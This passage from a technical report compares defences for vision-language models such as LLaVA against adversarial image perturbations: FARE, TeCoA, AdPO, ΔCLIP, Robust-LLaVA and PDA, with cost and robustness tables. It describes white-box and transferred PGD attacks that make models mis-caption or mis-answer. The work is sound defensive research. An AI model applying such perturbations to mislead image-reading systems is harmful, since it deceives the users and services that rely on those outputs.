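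$$p^* = \frac{C_u - C_h}{(C_u - C_h) + (T_h - T_u)}$$

The numerator is the score the defence loses on clean images, and the last bracket is the score it gains on attacked images. For FARE trained at 2/255 and attack images built on undefended OpenFlamingo, the loss is 115.5 − 109.9 = 5.6 points and the gain is 115.9 − 25.5 = 90.4, so *p*\* = 5.6/(5.6 + 90.4), or about 6%. The table repeats the calculation for COCO captions with other encoders and attacks. The TeCoA proxy scores come from *VEAttack*.

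| Attack | Encoder | Clean cost | Gain when attacked | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From OpenFlamingo, 4/255 | FARE, 2/255 | 5.6 | 90.4 | 6% |
| From OpenFlamingo, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 | 13.1 | 83.3 | 14% |
| From OpenFlamingo, 4/255 | TeCoA, 2/255 | 17.1 | 77.0 | 18% |
| From OpenFlamingo, 4/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | 27.2 | 68.0 | 29% |
| White-box, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 | 13.1 | 37.8 | 26% |
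| From TeCoA, 8/255 | FARE, 4/255 | 13.1 | 3.0 | 81% |

The break-even share is higher for the TeCoA proxy than for the white-box attack because images built on TeCoA harm the undefended model less, which leaves less for the defence to recover. If the attacker instead picks the best proxy for each target at 8/255, LLaVA scores 3.7 undefended and 25.1 with FARE, a gain of 21.4 points, and the break-even share is 38%.

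These percentages are rough because the budgets and attacks differ between rows, and the clean and attacked scores come from different sets of images. The break-even share of 6% would barely change if the true transferred score were 109.9 instead of 115.9. The 81% figure is much more sensitive because it depends on a gain of only 3.0 points. It would be 62% with a gain of 8 points, and with no gain FARE would never have the higher average score.

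The break-even share also depends on the task. In Wang and colleagues' tests of DAFT, the question-answering results imply a break-even share of 62% for FARE, though it is uncertain which encoder the proxy used.

Few services are likely to receive close to 6% attacked images, so judging by average scores alone, most developers should leave the encoder as it is. Hardening can still make sense because a wrong caption caused by an attacker can do more harm than a slightly vague caption of an ordinary photo. If one image in a thousand is attacked, FARE trained at 2/255 is worthwhile only if a point lost to an attack matters at least about 62 times as much as a point lost on a clean image. That may be true of a system that takes actions based on images, but probably isn't true of an app that sorts holiday pictures.

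### Training at a smaller budget

The simplest way to preserve more accuracy on clean images is to train against weaker perturbations, which requires no extra compute. Schlarmann and colleagues used FARE to train a small version of CLIP at 1/255 and another at 4/255. Average accuracy on clean images outside ImageNet fell from 64.1% to 60.5% with training at 1/255 and to 48.6% with training at 4/255. Under white-box attack at 4/255, the model trained at 1/255 scored 2.9% and the one trained at 4/255 scored 21.9%.

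For LLaVA, FARE at 2/255 is the better choice against undefended proxies, and FARE at 4/255 is better against white-box attacks. On COCO captions, the 4/255 version has the better average score only if more than 43% of images come from a white-box attacker. Nobody appears to have tested LLaVA with an encoder trained at 1/255. It might block images perturbed using ordinary CLIP while losing even less performance on unperturbed images, but it would probably do worse against hardened proxies.

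Developers of image classifiers can sometimes avoid most of the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images by training only against transferred images. PubDef used this approach and lost 0.2 points on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images. No comparable result exists for a VLM.

### AdPO: learning from preferred descriptions

*AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for teaching language models which of two answers people prefer. Here the preferred answer is the model's description of a clean picture, and the rejected one is its description of the same picture after an attack. AdPO needs no labels or human judgements.

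To save compute, the researchers train inside a small VLM, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model of 450 million parameters. For each ImageNet picture *x*, PGD finds a perturbed version *x*<sub>adv</sub> using the same embedding distance as FARE. The model then describes both, giving *y<sub>w</sub>* for the clean picture and *y<sub>l</sub>* for the perturbed one. The first part of the loss is

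$$L_{\text{PIO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{adv}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x_{\text{adv}})}\right)$$

where π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability under the model in training, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability under the original model, β is 0.1, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the clean description becomes more likely than it originally was and the misled description becomes less likely. Only the encoder's weights change, and the developer can then move the encoder into a full-sized LLaVA.

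This part doesn't train the model to describe perturbed images correctly, so a second part raises the probability of the correct description *y<sub>w</sub>* given the perturbed image *x*<sub>adv</sub>. The second part gives more weight to words that the model already assigns a high probability, which limits how much training changes the model's original behaviour. Without this weighting, the model's score fell from 73.6 to 70.0 on clean images and from 52.3 to 41.1 on attacked images.

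Under the formula, the first part of the loss changes the model even when the two descriptions are the same. Liu and colleagues also argue that it makes no change in this case, because neither description is then preferable, but the two descriptions go with different pictures. Training would therefore make the right description more likely for the clean picture and less likely for the perturbed one, and the second part of the loss has to counteract this.

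The next table compares encoders trained at 2/255, with white-box attacks on the whole of LLaVA.

| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1 | 0.0 | 84.5 |
| FARE | 109.9 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 | 80.8 |
| AdPO | 115.3 | 47.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 | 83.7 |

If these scores are right, AdPO removes nearly all of the loss in clean performance on captions and most of the loss on reading, while also improving robustness. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern on newer VLMs that don't use CLIP's encoder, so FARE's damage to reading is not limited to CLIP. Qwen2.5-VL's clean TextVQA accuracy falls from 79.3% to 65.1% with FARE but only to 79.2% with AdPO.

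The comparison calls for caution because the scores for CLIP and FARE are identical to the ones Schlarmann and colleagues published, so Liu and colleagues probably copied them. Schlarmann and colleagues computed those clean scores on all the available images, while *AdPO* describes an evaluation on 500. That difference alone could produce a gap as large as FARE's drop in clean scores at this budget. AdPO also scores slightly above the undefended model on several clean tests, such as COCO captions with Qwen2.5-VL (124.8 against 124.3), which suggests noise.

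The attacks may differ too. Schlarmann and colleagues ended their attacks with a slower, more precise stage, and for question-answering tasks they added attacks that push the model towards a particular wrong answer. *AdPO* describes neither, so its lead under attack may be partly due to an easier test.

Liu and colleagues say training AdPO takes about as much computation as training with earlier methods. It uses as many passes through ImageNet and PGD steps as FARE, but it also has the model generate two descriptions of each image and computes gradients through a language model. They rate AdPO's speed as medium and FARE's as fast, but don't give training times in hours. They don't test transferred images.

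### Adversarial training from the start

Brief fine-tuning changes an encoder that was trained on clean images. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead train a new CLIP, ΔCLIP, on perturbed images from the beginning. They use DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion web images, and mix the original captions with machine-written ones in equal parts.

At each training step, an attack perturbs a batch of images so that the model matches them to the wrong captions, and the model learns to match them to the right ones. The text encoder is trained beforehand on clean data and stays fixed. To save compute, training starts on 112 by 112 pixel images with two attack steps, then moves to 224 by 224 with three and 336 by 336 with four. With patches 14 pixels wide, the smallest images have 64 patches and the largest have 576.

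The researchers compared ΔCLIP with hardened versions of the original CLIP. ImageNet-A contains photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong, and ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. Scores are percentage accuracy.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | ImageNet-A, clean | ObjectNet, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, 336-pixel version | 76.6 | 0 | 77.5 | 71.7 |
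| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 | 42.5 | 19.8 | 39.6 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 | 35.4 | 23.7 | 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8 | 60.0 | 46.1 | 63.3 |

FARE's loss of accuracy on unperturbed images looks much larger here than in Schlarmann and colleagues' averages. The 224-pixel CLIP that FARE started from scores 70.8% on ImageNet-A, so fine-tuning removed two thirds of its accuracy on these harder photographs. ΔCLIP does far better but still scores 31 points below the original CLIP. ΔCLIP beats the original on drawings and sketches, and at finding the right caption for a picture.

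*Double Visual Defense* claims robustness with little or no loss of performance on clean images, but its comparison with the original CLIP can't establish this. ΔCLIP has a much larger network and was trained on more images with richer captions. These differences should improve performance on clean images, and may hide a loss caused by training on perturbed ones. A fair test would compare ΔCLIP with the same network trained on the same data without perturbations.

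Wang and colleagues report that ΔCLIP beats earlier hardened versions of CLIP by about 70 percentage points at recognising car models under attack, so robustness doesn't by itself prevent an encoder from telling similar cars apart. Much of FARE's loss on cars is probably due to brief training on pictures with too little of the relevant detail.

In the second stage of the defence, the researchers put ΔCLIP into LLaVA and train the whole VLM on instructions, while an attack perturbs each image to make the model predict the wrong next word. They report that robustness is about 30% better than with earlier methods on captions and about 20% better on questions. When they used the same procedure on a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the resulting model didn't work at all, so the second stage seems to depend on the first.

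This approach takes a lot of compute. According to Wang and colleagues, adversarial training often adds five to ten times the compute of ordinary training, and CLIP's ordinary training already takes far more than FARE. Few VLM developers have the compute to repeat ΔCLIP's training, though anyone can reuse the encoder once its developers release it.

### Robust-LLaVA: reusing a robust encoder

Malik and colleagues took that less demanding route, looking for image encoders that other researchers had already trained on perturbed images. To test whether each encoder could work with language, they fitted a single matrix that converts its vectors into CLIP's, then measured how well the converted vectors and CLIP's text encoder classified attacked images. Encoders trained only on ImageNet lost much of their robustness in the conversion. Two much larger encoders, ViT-H and ViT-G, which had been trained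 on perturbed web images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet, kept theirs.

These encoders produce vectors unlike CLIP's, so a developer can't just swap them into LLaVA, as they can with FARE. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA again around each one, which lets the language model adapt to the new vectors. The table gives the resulting scores; the white-box attacks are at 4/255. The scores are comparable only with one another.

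| Encoder in LLaVA | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.5 | 3.6 | 44.1 | 0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 117.3 | 35.1 | 33.4 | 9.7 |
| Robust ViT-H | 108.4 | 73.6 | 25.1 | 15.9 |
| Robust ViT-G | 110.4 | 76.6 | 24.3 | 14.5 |

The extra robustness further reduces performance on clean images. With ViT-G, LLaVA loses 16 points on clean COCO images, compared with 9 for FARE, and its score on TextVQA, which tests questions about text in images, falls by 45%. Malik and colleagues call this clean performance comparable to the best earlier defences, which overstates the TextVQA result. The final fine-tuning on ImageNet labels may be partly responsible, since it rewards recognising the main object but not preserving small text.

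Whether the added robustness is worth the loss on clean images again depends on the attacker. Under white-box attack at 4/255, ViT-G does better than FARE on captioning once about 14% of images are attacked. Attacks transferred from an undefended proxy harm neither encoder, so FARE is better in that case because it handles clean images better. Attacks transferred from hardened proxies would be a more informative comparison.

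A developer who adopts one of these encoders has to run a full round of LLaVA training. This takes far less compute than adversarial training on web-scale data, but more than copying in a FARE encoder. A larger encoder also takes more compute for every image it processes after that.

### Leaving the weights alone

A developer can avoid retraining by changing the questions given to the VLM, because a perturbation fitted to one wording may fail on others. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) uses a separate language model to rewrite each question in five ways and split each version into three simpler questions. The VLM answers all 15 about the same image. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and a majority vote among the five results decides the final answer.

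The following results are for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters and white-box PGD at 2/255. The caption score is CLIPScore, a similarity measure, not CIDEr.

| Defence | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 0.858 | 0.753 |
| TeCoA | 78.7% | 68.9% | 0.811 | 0.783 |
| FARE | 82.8% | 70.3% | 0.835 | 0.806 |
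| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 0.860 | 0.774 |

PDA does not reduce performance on unperturbed images in these tasks, though FARE still protects captions better. The attack used to test PDA was fairly weak, leaving the undefended model with 44.5% accuracy on VQAv2, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues' attack left it with 2.9% at the same perturbation budget. Compressing each image as a JPEG raised accuracy under PDA's version of the attack to 68%, so these perturbations were easy to disrupt.

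Xu and colleagues also ran attacks that account for the rewording, and PDA's accuracy fell only to between 70% and 74%. A harder test would attack the encoder alone as strongly as possible. Such an attack doesn't depend on the question, so rewording the question protects less against it.

In a transfer test, the researchers perturbed images using LLaVA and showed them to commercial models. PDA raised GPT-5's accuracy on VQAv2 from 81% to 90%. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with the perturbation, because asking many questions can also improve answers about unperturbed images. On another dataset, PDA raised LLaVA's accuracy on unperturbed images from 62.5% to 75.8%. The researchers don't report accuracy on unperturbed images for the commercial models.

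PDA slows the model down. The 13-billion-parameter LLaVA took 4.5 seconds to answer without a defence and 15.5 seconds with the full method. A lighter version, which only rewrites the question and takes a vote, took 5.5 seconds, but it works only when the possible answers are known in advance, which rules out captioning.
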